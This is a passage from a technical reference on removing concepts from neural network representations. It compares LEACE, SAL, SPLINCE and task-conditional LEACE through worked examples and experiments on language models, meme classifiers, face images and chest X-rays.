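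The range matters for a frozen classifier, because its weights cannot adjust. In the two-concept example, the three projections with the same kernel leave these representations, where t stands for w − 0.6z:

- LEACE: (0, t)
- SAL: (−0.44t, 0.74t)
- SPLINCE: (0.94t, 1.56t)

SPLINCE preserves the covariance with W as intended. The second number's covariance with W stays at 0.25, whereas LEACE lowers it to 0.16. But SPLINCE achieves this by amplifying t, which still contains Z. The table shows how much each projection changes the output of a frozen classifier that computes 1/2 + w:

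| Projection | Z and W match (80% of inputs) | Z and W differ (20%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete z only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SAL | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| SPLINCE | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The average false effect is 0.30 for all three guarded representations. SPLINCE reduces the error for typical inputs but increases it for unusual ones by enough to cancel the gain. This tie is specific to the example, because a representation with more dimensions gives SPLINCE more room, but a projection can still keep a concept's covariance without keeping the concept itself.

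### SPLINCE in experiments

Holstege and colleagues first tested SPLINCE with retrained, regularised classifiers. One task was to recognise biographies of professors after removing gender, and the other was to recognise toxic comments after removing their language (English, German or French). They varied how strongly the concept and the task label correlated in training and tested on data without that correlation. The stronger the training correlation, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of task label and concept where each method did worst.

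Experiments with frozen language models are closer to what a causal explanation requires. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models and measured how likely each was to continue a sentence about a worker with "he" instead of "she". Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual gender score. "Plumber" has a high stereotype score, while "waiter" has a high factual score and "waitress" a low one. They wanted to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep the influence of factual gender.

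Without removal, one additional point of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 to 3.98, depending on the model. After the projections, the factor was 0.79 to 0.88. The corresponding factors for the factual score were:

| Model | No removal | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

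This is a good result for debiasing, since SPLINCE preserved more of the factual signal than the other methods in every model. But a counterfactual representation should leave the influence of factual gender unchanged. By that standard, LEACE did better in both Llama 2 models. SPLINCE made the factual score considerably more influential than it had been, and it came closer to the original value than LEACE only in Llama 3.

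All nine stereotype factors were below 1, the value that would mean no influence. Among professions with the same factual score, the edited models were therefore slightly less likely to say "he" when the profession was stereotypically male. Linear guardedness would produce this reversal if the factual and stereotype scores are positively correlated, just as it gives z a negative weight in w − 0.6z.

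On a second dataset, Winobias, the models had to identify which of two professions a pronoun referred to. In some sentences the correct answer contradicted a gender stereotype, as when "she" referred to a mechanic. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other projections did in two of the three models, especially on these sentences.

Holstege and colleagues showed the amplification in photographs. They chose 10,000 CelebA images in which smiling and glasses matched 90% of the time, then used SPLINCE to remove smiling while keeping the covariance with glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without. These changes make glasses easier for a linear classifier to detect, but they would not appear in a photograph of the same person not smiling.

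Holstege et al. say they have no theory of when preserving covariance works better than making the smallest edit. They also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where it can distort representations. Researchers often need to intervene in those layers to learn how a network uses a concept. He et al. argue that the underlying conflict comes from requiring zero covariance with Z across all inputs, regardless of which projection is used. Their task-conditional version of LEACE drops that requirement.

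## Can concept vectors be changed so that none can be rebuilt from the others?

Changing concept vectors can stop a particular decoder from rebuilding one from the others, but a new decoder can usually do so again unless the change has destroyed the concepts. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tried this approach, which they call de-confounding, in their meme classifier. Their method edits the 18 concept vectors once, for all memes, whereas the projections described so far edit the representation of every input. Other researchers have pushed concept vectors towards right angles with each other, which reduces side effects in some tests but does not make the concepts independent.

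### How the meme classifier uses its concepts

The classifier is built on VisualBERT, a version of BERT that processes text and images together. The weighted sum of concept vectors that it receives with each meme is the latent:

L = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₈c₁₈

The vector cᵢ stands for concept i and is the same for every meme. The weight wᵢ varies, because it has a fixed part for each concept and a part that depends on the meme's text. To compute the second part, the network multiplies each word's vector by a learned matrix, compares the result with the concept vector, and averages the words so that better matches count for more. It then turns the length s of that average into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula s²/(1 + s²). A length of 0.5 gives 0.2, and a length of 3 gives 0.9.

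Removing concept i leaves L₋ᵢ = L − wᵢcᵢ.

Gradient reversal is used here to keep the network from ignoring the latent, whereas in CausaLM it removes a concept. The network could learn to ignore the latent because a meme's text and image usually contain enough information to classify it. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore add two classifiers that also predict whether the meme is offensive, one from the latent alone and the other from VisualBERT's output for the text and image alone. Reversed gradients train the network to make both of them fail, while the main classifier, which has all the inputs, has to succeed. The network then has to use the latent and the meme together. In an extreme case, the latent could hold a random bit and the rest of the network could compute whether that bit matches the correct label. The two together would determine the label, though neither would reveal it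 alone.

This training makes the classifier depend on the concepts, but it may also make them less meaningful. If a high weight on "racism" reliably indicated an offensive meme, the latent alone would help predict the label, and the reversed gradient would push the network away from using the concept that way.

### The theorem

The worry behind de-confounding is that "holocaust" can be rebuilt from a latent that still contains "nazism". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore train a decoder D, written W̄ in their paper, to output each concept vector when given the latent without it:

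D L₋ᵢ = cᵢ for every i

They then compute P, the projection onto D's null space, and replace every concept vector cᵢ with Pcᵢ. They took the idea from iterative null-space projection (INLP). According to their theorem, D outputs zero for every latent built from the new vectors, whichever concept is missing.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The new latent is the projection of the old one, because w₁Pc₁ + … + w₁₈Pc₁₈ = PL.
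2. By the definition of a null space, DPx = 0 for every vector x. D therefore outputs zero both for PL and for each term wᵢPcᵢ.
3. The new latent without concept i is PL − wᵢPcᵢ, so D outputs zero for that as well.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't use the fact that D rebuilds concepts, so it would hold equally if D were a matrix of random numbers. The theorem describes what the old decoder does with the new vectors, and that decoder is the easiest one to stop from rebuilding concepts.

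### What another decoder can do

(The derivations under this heading are this reference's own.)

If the weights are fixed and nonzero, and the concept vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), an exact D always exists. Each concept is missing from exactly one of the 18 reduced latents, so the reduced latents sum to 17L. They therefore determine L, and subtracting L₋ᵢ from L gives wᵢcᵢ. This means the reduced latents are also linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any outputs, including the missing concepts.

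With three concepts and weights of 1, for example,

c₁ = (L₋₂ + L₋₃ − L₋₁)/2.

Suppose the three concept vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles to each other. The latent without the first concept is (0, 1, 1). A decoder can add up its three numbers, halve the total to get 1, and subtract each number from 1. The output is (1, 0, 0), the missing vector. The same rule works for the other two concepts.

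This decoder works by elimination, like a teacher who finds the absent pupil by checking who is present. It doesn't need any correlation between the concepts, and it learns nothing about the meme, because the vector for "holocaust" is the same whether or not a meme is about the Holocaust. Rebuilding cᵢ is therefore different from the recovery that correlated concepts make possible, which would mean inferring from the weight on "nazism" that the meme probably had a high weight on "holocaust" too. As long as the projected vectors remain independent, a linear reader can still work out all the remaining weights from the latent and make that inference. (Whether this kind of recovery is an error at all depends on which effect the researchers want to measure.)

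The projection's effect on the concepts depends on which exact decoder training finds. The decoder with the smallest weights, the minimum-norm solution, responds only to directions within the 18-dimensional span of the concept vectors. Its null space consists of all directions perpendicular to that span, so the projection turns every concept vector into zero. No decoder can then rebuild any concept, but the latent is zero for every meme and every concept's estimated effect is zero.

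With other exact decoders, projection can leave enough information to rebuild the concepts. Let c₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), again with weights of 1, so that removing either concept leaves the other. Given a vector (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), the decoder that outputs (x₂ + x₄, x₁ + x₃, 0, 0) turns each concept into the other, as required. Projecting onto its null space gives the new vectors (½, 0, −½, 0) and (0, ½, 0, −½). The old decoder outputs zero for both because ½ and −½ cancel. A new decoder that outputs (2x₂, 2x₁, 0, 0) ignores the last two numbers and rebuilds each original concept from the other's new vector.

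The same happens whenever the projected vectors stay independent, because the argument for an exact decoder then applies to them too. Repeating the procedure could stop this only by making the vectors dependent. Different mixtures of concepts would then produce the same latent, and the classifier could not tell them apart.

In the real classifier the weights vary from meme to meme, so no linear decoder can be exact. Doubling all the weights would double the decoder's output but leave the vector it has to rebuild unchanged. Projection may still delete the concepts. With two perpendicular concepts, the best least-squares decoder turns each into a multiple of the other. If the average weights are not zero, neither multiple is zero, so the decoder responds to both directions and a strict projection onto its null space deletes both. The result extends to any number of independent concepts. But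 Bandyopadhyay and colleagues train a neural network as the decoder, which will only approximate the best solution, and software may treat directions to which the decoder responds very weakly as part of its null space. How much of each concept survived in their experiment therefore has to be measured.

### Results with and without de-confounding

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used 7,840 memes for training and 660 for testing. Annotators marked which of the 18 concepts were relevant to each offensive test meme, and the researchers compared these labels with the five concepts with the largest estimated effects. Recall is the share of the relevant concepts that appear among the five, and precision is the share of the five that are relevant. The researchers define mean average precision as the average of the precision for the top one, two, three, four and five concepts.

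One test meme had four relevant concepts: "holocaust", "nazism", "genocide" and "extremism". The five with the largest effects were "violence", "holocaust", "nazism", "anti-muslim" and "terrorism". Two of them were relevant, so recall was 0.5 and precision 0.4. The averages over the test memes were lower:

| Version | Recall | Precision | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
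| Without de-confounding | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Without gradient reversal | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Without text-dependent weights | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

De-confounding made all three scores slightly worse. Choosing five of the 18 concepts at random would give an expected recall of 5/18, or 0.28, so the full method did no better than chance at identifying the concepts annotators considered relevant. The version without de-confounding was only just above chance. Each figure comes from one data split and one random seed, so the differences between versions may be partly noise.

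The estimated effects can be correct even when the score is low, because a classifier may use concepts that people consider irrelevant. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues defend de-confounding by comparing average effects across concepts. Without it, these averages differed widely, and some concepts ranked near the top whatever the meme. De-confounding made both the averages and the variation around them similar for all concepts. They see this as a sign that the method is no longer biased toward certain concepts, and consider the full version more trustworthy despite its lower scores.

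But there is no obvious reason why 18 concepts should affect a classifier's predictions equally. A concept such as "funny", which annotators were told to assign to non-offensive memes, might well affect them more than "international relation" does. The concepts would probably also have similar effects if the projection had removed most of what distinguished their vectors. In the extreme case of the minimum-norm decoder, all the effects would be zero and therefore equal.

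Another experiment in the paper is consistent with a loss of content but does not establish it. The researchers trained a simple classifier, a support vector machine, to predict the meme model's output. Given VisualBERT's output for the text, image and latent together, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.62 (F1 combines precision and recall). Adding the concepts, ranked by their estimated effects, raised this only to 0.63, perhaps because VisualBERT's output already reflected the latent. The ranking alone gave only 0.46. Rankings from methods that trace a prediction back to the model's inputs gave between 0.42 and 0.68, but the researchers computed those without de-confounding. They also argue that a ranking can be easy to learn from without reflecting causes. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why the estimated effects carry so little information about the output they are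 supposed to explain.

De-confounding did raise recall for five of the six input-attribution methods, by 0.01 to 0.04. Such a consistent improvement would be surprising if the concept vectors had become completely empty. But all of these figures are close to chance, and recall for the sixth method fell from 0.32 to 0.27. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the concept vectors before and after the projection or the accuracy of a newly trained decoder, which together would show whether the projection erased the concepts or only hid them from D.

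Even a projection that worked as intended would leave the concept in the meme's text and image, which VisualBERT still receives.

### Pushing concept directions towards right angles

A more direct way to separate concept vectors is to penalise the overlap between them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to concept activation vectors, which are directions in a trained network's representation estimated from labelled examples. Estimating each direction separately tends to give correlated concepts similar directions. In the CelebA photographs, for instance, "beard" and "necktie" both occur mostly in pictures of men.

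Erogullari and colleagues estimate all the directions together by minimising

loss = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV measures how poorly the directions fit the labelled examples. Each row of C is one concept direction, scaled to length one, so the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines of the angles between directions. A cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes the ones on the diagonal, where each direction is compared with itself, so the second term adds up the squared cosines of all pairs, counting each pair twice. The weight α sets how much perpendicular directions matter compared with fitting the examples.

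The two-concept example shows how this can help. With the method that Erogullari and colleagues use as their baseline, the estimated direction is the difference between the average representations with and without a concept. That is (1, 0.6) for Z and (0.6, 1) for W, and the cosine between them is 0.88. Rotating both by the same amount until they are perpendicular gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the axes along which the example actually encodes the concepts. Deleting the corrected direction for Z leaves (0, w), the right counterfactual, whereas deleting the original one would leave a multiple of w − 0.6z. A new probe could still predict Z from w, since right angles between directions don't change how often the concepts occur together. (The figures for this example are again arithmetic from the set-up.)

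The correction works here because the network was assumed to encode the concepts at right angles. But in the earlier example of overlap without correlation, Z adds (1, 0) to the representation and W adds (0.6, 0.8), and the baseline would estimate both directions correctly. Rotating them until they are perpendicular turns Z's direction into (0.95, −0.32), which equals 1.19 times the true vector for Z minus 0.40 times the true vector for W. Using it to insert Z would also partly remove W.

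Erogullari and colleagues tested the penalty on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before, though the direction for "pale skin" improved and the one for "young" became worse. Values of α between 0.0001 and 1 worked well in one set of tests, but much larger values caused a sharp drop in AUROC. L_CAV is an important safeguard because it rises if the directions stop corresponding to their concepts, and the projection of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues has no such term.

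The researchers also used the directions to change what a network does. With an image generator, adding the original direction for "necktie" also gave people moustaches and glasses, while adding the perpendicular direction produced only the tie. They show this in example images and don't count how often it happens. They then trained a classifier for blond hair on photographs where they had added a timestamp to 40% of the blond examples but only 0.5% of the others, so the classifier learned to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Deleting the original timestamp direction made the classifier slightly more accurate on images with added timestamps, but much less accurate on clean ones. Deleting the perpendicular direction gave good accuracy on both. These accuracy results are stronger evidence than the angles because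 they measure the damage to the classifier's predictions.

### Do perpendicular directions act independently?

There is a theoretical reason to expect perpendicular directions to interfere less. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, study sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary of "features". They compare the actual effect of changing one feature with an ideal in which no other feature's value changes, and prove that

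average mismatch ≤ B + ½‖A‖²δ²(d − 1)μ.

The mismatch is the squared difference between the two sets of output probabilities. B reflects errors that exist before the change, δ is the size of the change, d is the number of features, and μ is the average squared overlap between two different features. A is the matrix that translates features into output scores, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Reducing μ lowers the limit on the mismatch, but some overlap is unavoidable because the dictionary contains more features than the representation has dimensions.

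The theorem assumes that we read each feature by measuring the representation along that feature's vector, and it places no restrictions on A. Even in the ideal case, one feature can influence many outputs, so a small mismatch does not show that a feature affects only one concept.

In their main experiment, Miller and colleagues placed an autoencoder with 65,536 features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a language model. They trained it with a penalty on overlap and then adapted the rest of the model to it. While the model solved arithmetic word problems, they replaced the feature for one man's name with the feature for another, in 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The new name appeared in about 74.9% of the solutions with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without one. Accuracy was similar in both cases, but this is a weak test of interference because, as they acknowledge, the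 answer doesn't depend on the name. The strongest penalty did slightly better than none on two more direct measures of unintended change, while the two weaker penalties did worse. Because the method retrains the model, it can't explain what the original model was doing.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, provide the clearest evidence that concepts represented separately may still not change independently when one of them is manipulated. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on representations from two language models. Most features predicted only one concept. They then raised the feature most closely associated with each concept to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed.

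They defined a feature's selectivity as the change in its own concept divided by the sum of the changes in all the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the correlation between concepts in the training data. So in every setting, the typical feature changed the other concepts more, in total, than its own. Some features were much more selective, with the best reaching 1.29.

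Yet the features hardly interacted. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result almost perfectly matched the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 means an exact match. Features can combine this way and still have low selectivity. Suppose that one feature raises a model's score for positive sentiment by 2 and its score for past tense by 1, and that another raises them by 1 and 2. Changing both raises each score by 3, the sum of the separate effects, although neither feature is selective. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to observe a model's output to establish independence, and suggest that methods which optimise for perpendicular features may not find independent mechanisms. They did not vary the angles between features, so their experiment doesn't show how much a penalty on overlap would have helped.

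A steering vector is the difference between a model's average representations for examples with and without a trait, and adding it to the representation strengthens the trait. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on two traits at once and measured how much the score for one varied as they changed the strength of the other. For pairs with similar directions (average cosine 0.756), the standard deviation of the score averaged 1.508. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.028), but the standard deviation was still 0.571 for wealth-seeking and 0.316 for short-sightedness. Less overlap went along with less interference, but did not eliminate it.

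Ogasawara and colleagues reduced the interference by giving each trait its own coordinate and setting that coordinate to a chosen value, instead of adding a fixed amount. The average for the similar pairs fell from 1.508 to 0.827. The separate coordinates don't explain the whole drop, because setting values without them also lowered the average, to 0.975 or 0.355 depending on which trait the researchers steered first. The order did not matter when each trait had its own coordinate.

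The angle between two concept vectors may change from one layer to the next. *ORBIT* (2026) finds that the vectors for two attributes can be almost perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Making two vectors perpendicular at a single layer therefore does not determine how later layers will combine them.

Right angles may also be a result of independence rather than a way to produce it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) presents a theory predicting that a network will use perpendicular subspaces for factors that are conditionally independent in the process that generates its data. If that is right, a network is less likely to encode correlated concepts such as "holocaust" and "nazism" at right angles, and a penalty could impose an arrangement the network does not use.

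Correlated concepts are also hard to separate because the examples that would distinguish them are rare. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make a model warm without making it sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. Before steering, it preferred the warm answer to 61.5% of test questions and the sycophantic answer to 85.0%. Ordinary steering towards warmth and against sycophancy lowered the warm figure to 30.0% and the sycophantic figure to 51.5%. With separate coordinates, the sycophantic figure was again 51.5%, but the warm figure was 43.0%, still well below the original 61.5%. When the researchers plotted their training examples, they found almost none that were warm but not sycophantic, even though they had designed each example to show only one of the traits.

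## Should removal hold across all inputs or within each value of the correlated concept?

To estimate the effect of a concept Z with everything else held fixed, researchers should usually remove Z within each value of the correlated concept W rather than across all inputs. When Z and W are associated, a representation cannot meet both criteria and still carry a linear signal for W. He et al. prove this and propose a version of LEACE that removes Z within each value of W. However, they designed it for privacy, and it can still give a wrong estimate of how strongly a frozen classifier relies on Z.

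### Why the two targets conflict

Global guardedness, the linear guardedness that LEACE and SPLINCE provide, means that E′ and Z have zero covariance over all inputs. Conditional guardedness means that they have zero covariance both among inputs with W and among inputs without W. Among inputs that share a value of W, those with Z then have the same average representation as those without Z.

In the two-concept example, (0, w) is conditionally guarded because w is constant once W is fixed, but it is not globally guarded. The expression w − 0.6z is globally guarded but not conditionally guarded, because it still varies with z once W is fixed.

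The law of total covariance shows why a representation has to fail one of the two standards. It splits the covariance between Z and a number in the representation into a part that arises within values of W and a part that arises from the difference between them:

Cov(E′, Z) = [(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁] + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of inputs that have W. Among those inputs, c₁ is the covariance between the number and Z, μ₁ is the number's average, and ρ₁ is the share that have Z. The symbols with a zero describe the inputs without W. In the example, q is 0.5, ρ₁ is 0.8 and ρ₀ is 0.2, which gives:

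| Number | Within values of W | Between values of W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| w − 0.6z | −0.096 | 0.096 | 0 |

(These figures, like all others for the example, are arithmetic from the set-up.)

Global guardedness makes the total covariance zero, and conditional guardedness makes the part within values of W zero. If both hold, the part between values of W must also be zero, so either ρ₁ = ρ₀ and Z and W are not associated, or μ₁ = μ₀ and the representation has lost its linear signal for W. If Z and W are associated, a globally guarded representation that keeps this signal must have covariance within at least one value of W to cancel the part between values, as w − 0.6z does.

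The conflict is less complete when W has more than two values. Suppose W has three equally common values, A, B and C, and Z is present in 20%, 50% and 80% of the inputs with each. A number that is 1 for B and 0 otherwise meets both standards, because a third of the inputs with Z have B and so do a third of the inputs without Z. But this number is the same for A and C, so it leaves out the difference between them, which is the part of W correlated with Z.

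### Independence and separation

Nonlinear removal runs into the same conflict. Suppose a classifier takes E′ as input and outputs "yes" for a share a of the inputs with W and a share b of those without it, regardless of Z. In the example, it outputs "yes" for 0.8a + 0.2b of the inputs with Z and 0.2a + 0.8b of those without. If E′ is independent of Z, these two expressions must be equal, so a = b and the output carries no information about W. He et al. prove this for any score computed from E′, linear or not.

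Fairness researchers already knew of the conflict between removal across all inputs and removal within each value of the correlated concept. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group would repay a loan, but only 20% in another. A lender who could predict repayment perfectly would make no errors in either group, but would approve 80% of one and 20% of the other. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to make some type of error more often in one group than in the other. Equal approval rates are called independence, and equal error rates are called separation. When a yes-or-no outcome is more common in one group, only decisions unrelated to the outcome satisfy both.

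### What W reveals by itself

Conditional removal leaves in place whatever W implies about Z. The best AUROC obtainable from W alone, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling, is 1/2 + |β|/2, where β is the difference in the rate of W between inputs with and without Z. The formula comes from drawing one random input with Z and one without, then guessing that the one with W has Z. In the example, this guess is right for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and wrong for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In the other 32%, both inputs have the same value of W, so the guess is random and right half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

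A reader's AUROC for Z can stay below the ceiling even when conditional leakage is severe. In the example, ranking inputs by the score w − 0.6z gives an AUROC of only 0.64, but anyone who knows both the score and W can work out Z for every input.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) had already called the unavoidable part a task's "fundamental leakage". Anyone who learns the task label also learns whatever the label implies about other attributes. The researchers asked whether a useful representation could reveal nothing more than this about any attribute. The term "least privilege" comes from a security rule that a program should have only the access it needs.

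They prove that a representation can't help predict the label without revealing something else about the input if every input could have received any label, which is realistic for subjective labels such as whether a face is attractive. Suppose a representation raises the accuracy of predicting the label from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. It must then improve an attacker's accuracy in guessing some attribute by at least about that factor, even if the attacker already knows the label. Intuitively, a representation can only predict a noisy label by reflecting features of the input, and the label doesn't fully determine those features. The limit need not apply when the input determines the label, because the representation can then consist of the label alone, as (0, w) does in the two-concept example.

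Stadler and colleagues tested this on 13,143 photographs of faces, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task. For every task, an attacker who knew the task label gained more accuracy on some other attribute than the network gained on the task. When they used gradient reversal to suppress the attribute that leaked most, the attacker still gained more on a different attribute than the network gained on the task.

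This is a problem for anyone who wants to publish representations safely. It matters less for causal explanation, where the aim is to remove one named concept and leave the others in place.

### Task-conditional LEACE

LEACE deletes the direction that covaries with Z over all inputs, and part of that covariance comes from W. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the method of He and colleagues, deletes only what covaries with Z among inputs with the same W:

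1. Divide the labelled inputs into those with W and those without. In each group, compute the covariance between Z and every number in the representation. This gives two vectors, c₁ and c₀.
2. Whiten the representation, using the covariances over all inputs together.
3. Delete the directions of the two whitened vectors.
4. Undo the whitening.

The map has the same formula as LEACE, except that the projection P covers up to two directions instead of one. Researchers need labels for Z and W to fit the map but not to apply it, since it is the same for every input. It changes the representation the least of all linear maps that achieve conditional guardedness.

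In the two-concept example, c₁ and c₀ are both (0.16, 0), so the map changes only the first number, z. The best linear prediction of z from w is 0.6w, and the map subtracts the remainder, z − 0.6w, which is the part of z that W does not explain. This turns (z, w) into (0.6w, w), which is a smaller edit than setting z to zero but still sufficient.

Both numbers now depend only on W. A new probe still predicts Z for 80% of inputs, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can do better. With real representations, this limit isn't guaranteed for nonlinear probes, because the method only equalises averages.

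### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A collapsed lung (W) appeared in 3,196 images, a chest tube (Z) in 1,423, and both in 1,253. These counts give a β of about 0.77.

They fitted the removal on one set of patients, trained attackers on another and tested on a third. Each attacker was a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. The table gives AUROCs for their main encoder, RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays. "Within diagnoses" means that the attacker received the diagnosis (whether the lung had collapsed) as an input and ranked only images with the same diagnosis, so W alone would score 0.5.

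| | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042, about three quarters less. Leakage within diagnoses was practically the same for both methods. Some of the regained performance could have come from the tubes, which a classifier can use as a shortcut to the diagnosis. But the probe's score for telling collapsed lungs from healthy ones when neither image showed a tube also rose, from 0.808 with LEACE to 0.854 with TC-LEACE.

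TC-LEACE is meant to keep the association between tubes and collapsed lungs, so testing only attackers that aren't given the diagnosis penalises it for doing so. On that test alone, LEACE would look better, because its AUROC of 0.804 is lower than TC-LEACE's 0.857.

An AUROC of 0.767 within diagnoses is still far above 0.5, so neither method hid the tube from nonlinear attackers. Even the linear attacker reached 0.624 after TC-LEACE, which guarantees its result only on the data used to fit it. A follow-up analysis included the test images in the fitting data. Linear attackers then scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. Small neural networks scored 0.655 and 0.740. TC-LEACE therefore removed more than LEACE within each diagnosis when its guarantee applied, but nonlinear attackers could still detect the tube.

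With two other encoders, TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear probe's loss. Within each diagnosis, attackers did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, by 0.023 and 0.025.

An older method, which uses each image's tube label to subtract the average difference between images with and without a tube, increased leakage. Within diagnoses, neural networks detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.944, up from 0.877 with no removal. The two-concept example shows how this can happen. Subtracting the average difference turns (z, w) into (0, w − 0.6z), so the second number, which depended only on W, now depends on Z as well.

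### Face attributes

The chest X-rays provide only one pair of concepts, and their association is unusually strong. To see how the results vary, He and colleagues used four encoders and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, with |β| between 0 and 0.684. Smiling and high cheekbones had the strongest association.

After LEACE, attackers who knew W still averaged an AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder. If leakage is measured as AUROC above 0.5, 91.5% to 97.3% of the original leakage remained. TC-LEACE lowered the attackers' AUROC by a further 0.004 to 0.009, which makes little practical difference.

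TC-LEACE helped the linear probe for W mainly when the association was strong. Global guardedness distorts the scores in comparisons between images with different values of Z, so the relevant measure is the loss in those comparisons. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE reduced this loss by about two thirds. It made almost no difference in the middle third, and in the weakest third the loss was very slightly larger, probably because TC-LEACE deletes up to two directions instead of one. In the planned test over all 85 pairs, the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

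He et al. acknowledge that the practical case rests mainly on strongly associated concepts and on one medical pair. They studied only binary concepts and linear removal, and they offer no nonlinear method with a conditional target.

### From privacy to causal explanation

*LEACE* describes an ideal intervention as one that erases the target concept and leaves everything else unchanged, and argues that LEACE comes closer to this than earlier methods. But when concepts correlate, global guardedness makes this ideal impossible because it forces a linear score for W to shift with Z. Conditional guardedness does not require this shift, so it is the better objective for measuring a direct effect.

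It does not determine which projection to use, however. He and colleagues trained new probes after each removal, whereas a causal explanation requires a frozen classifier. The table shows the average change in output for two frozen classifiers in the two-concept example:

| Removal | Classifier that outputs Z | Classifier that outputs W |
|---|---|---|
| Delete z: (0, w) | 0.5 | 0 |
| LEACE: (0, w − 0.6z) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
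| TC-LEACE: (0.6w, w) | 0.32 | 0 |

TC-LEACE correctly estimates that Z has no effect on the classifier that outputs W. But it underestimates Z's effect on the other classifier, because it replaces z with the best prediction of z from w. The frozen classifier receives that prediction in place of z and outputs 0.8 or 0.2, as a classifier retrained on (0, w) would.

Deleting z also leaves the representation conditionally guarded and avoids this error, though it makes a larger edit. Researchers could also switch Z instead of deleting it, using the difference between averages within a value of W. Among inputs with W, the average representation with Z minus the average without it is (1, 0), which is what switching Z adds in this example. Over all inputs, the difference is (1, 0.6), so using it would change W too.

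### Overlap and missing controls

Conditional removal requires inputs labelled for both concepts, and both values of Z must occur within each value of W. If Z and W always matched, Z would never vary within either value of W, so both covariances would be zero and TC-LEACE would delete nothing.

A few examples that break the correlation may not be enough. He and colleagues required at least 50 fitting examples of each value of Z within each value of W. Their X-rays met this minimum, but only about 100 of the images used for each fit showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. In new images without a collapsed lung, linear attackers detected tubes better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

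With several controls, every combination of their values needs enough examples. For the meme classifier, removing "holocaust" leaves 17 other concepts with 131,072 possible combinations, but the training set has only 7,840 memes. A direct extension of TC-LEACE could also delete up to one direction per combination, and ten binary controls have 1,024 combinations, more than the 768 dimensions of a typical representation. Researchers with many controls would therefore have to make an assumption about how the controls combine, such as that Z shifts the representation the same way whatever the controls' values are.

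Leaving out a control also causes errors. Suppose the representation is (z, w₁, w₂), where each control matches Z in 80% of inputs and the controls are independent given Z. If an analyst conditions only on the first control, TC-LEACE partly deletes the second, because the second still carries information about Z. The output of a frozen classifier that reports the second control then changes by 0.19 on average, when it should not change at all because the classifier ignores Z. Global LEACE would change the output by 0.30, so conditioning on one control reduces the error here but does not eliminate it.

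### Which concepts to condition on

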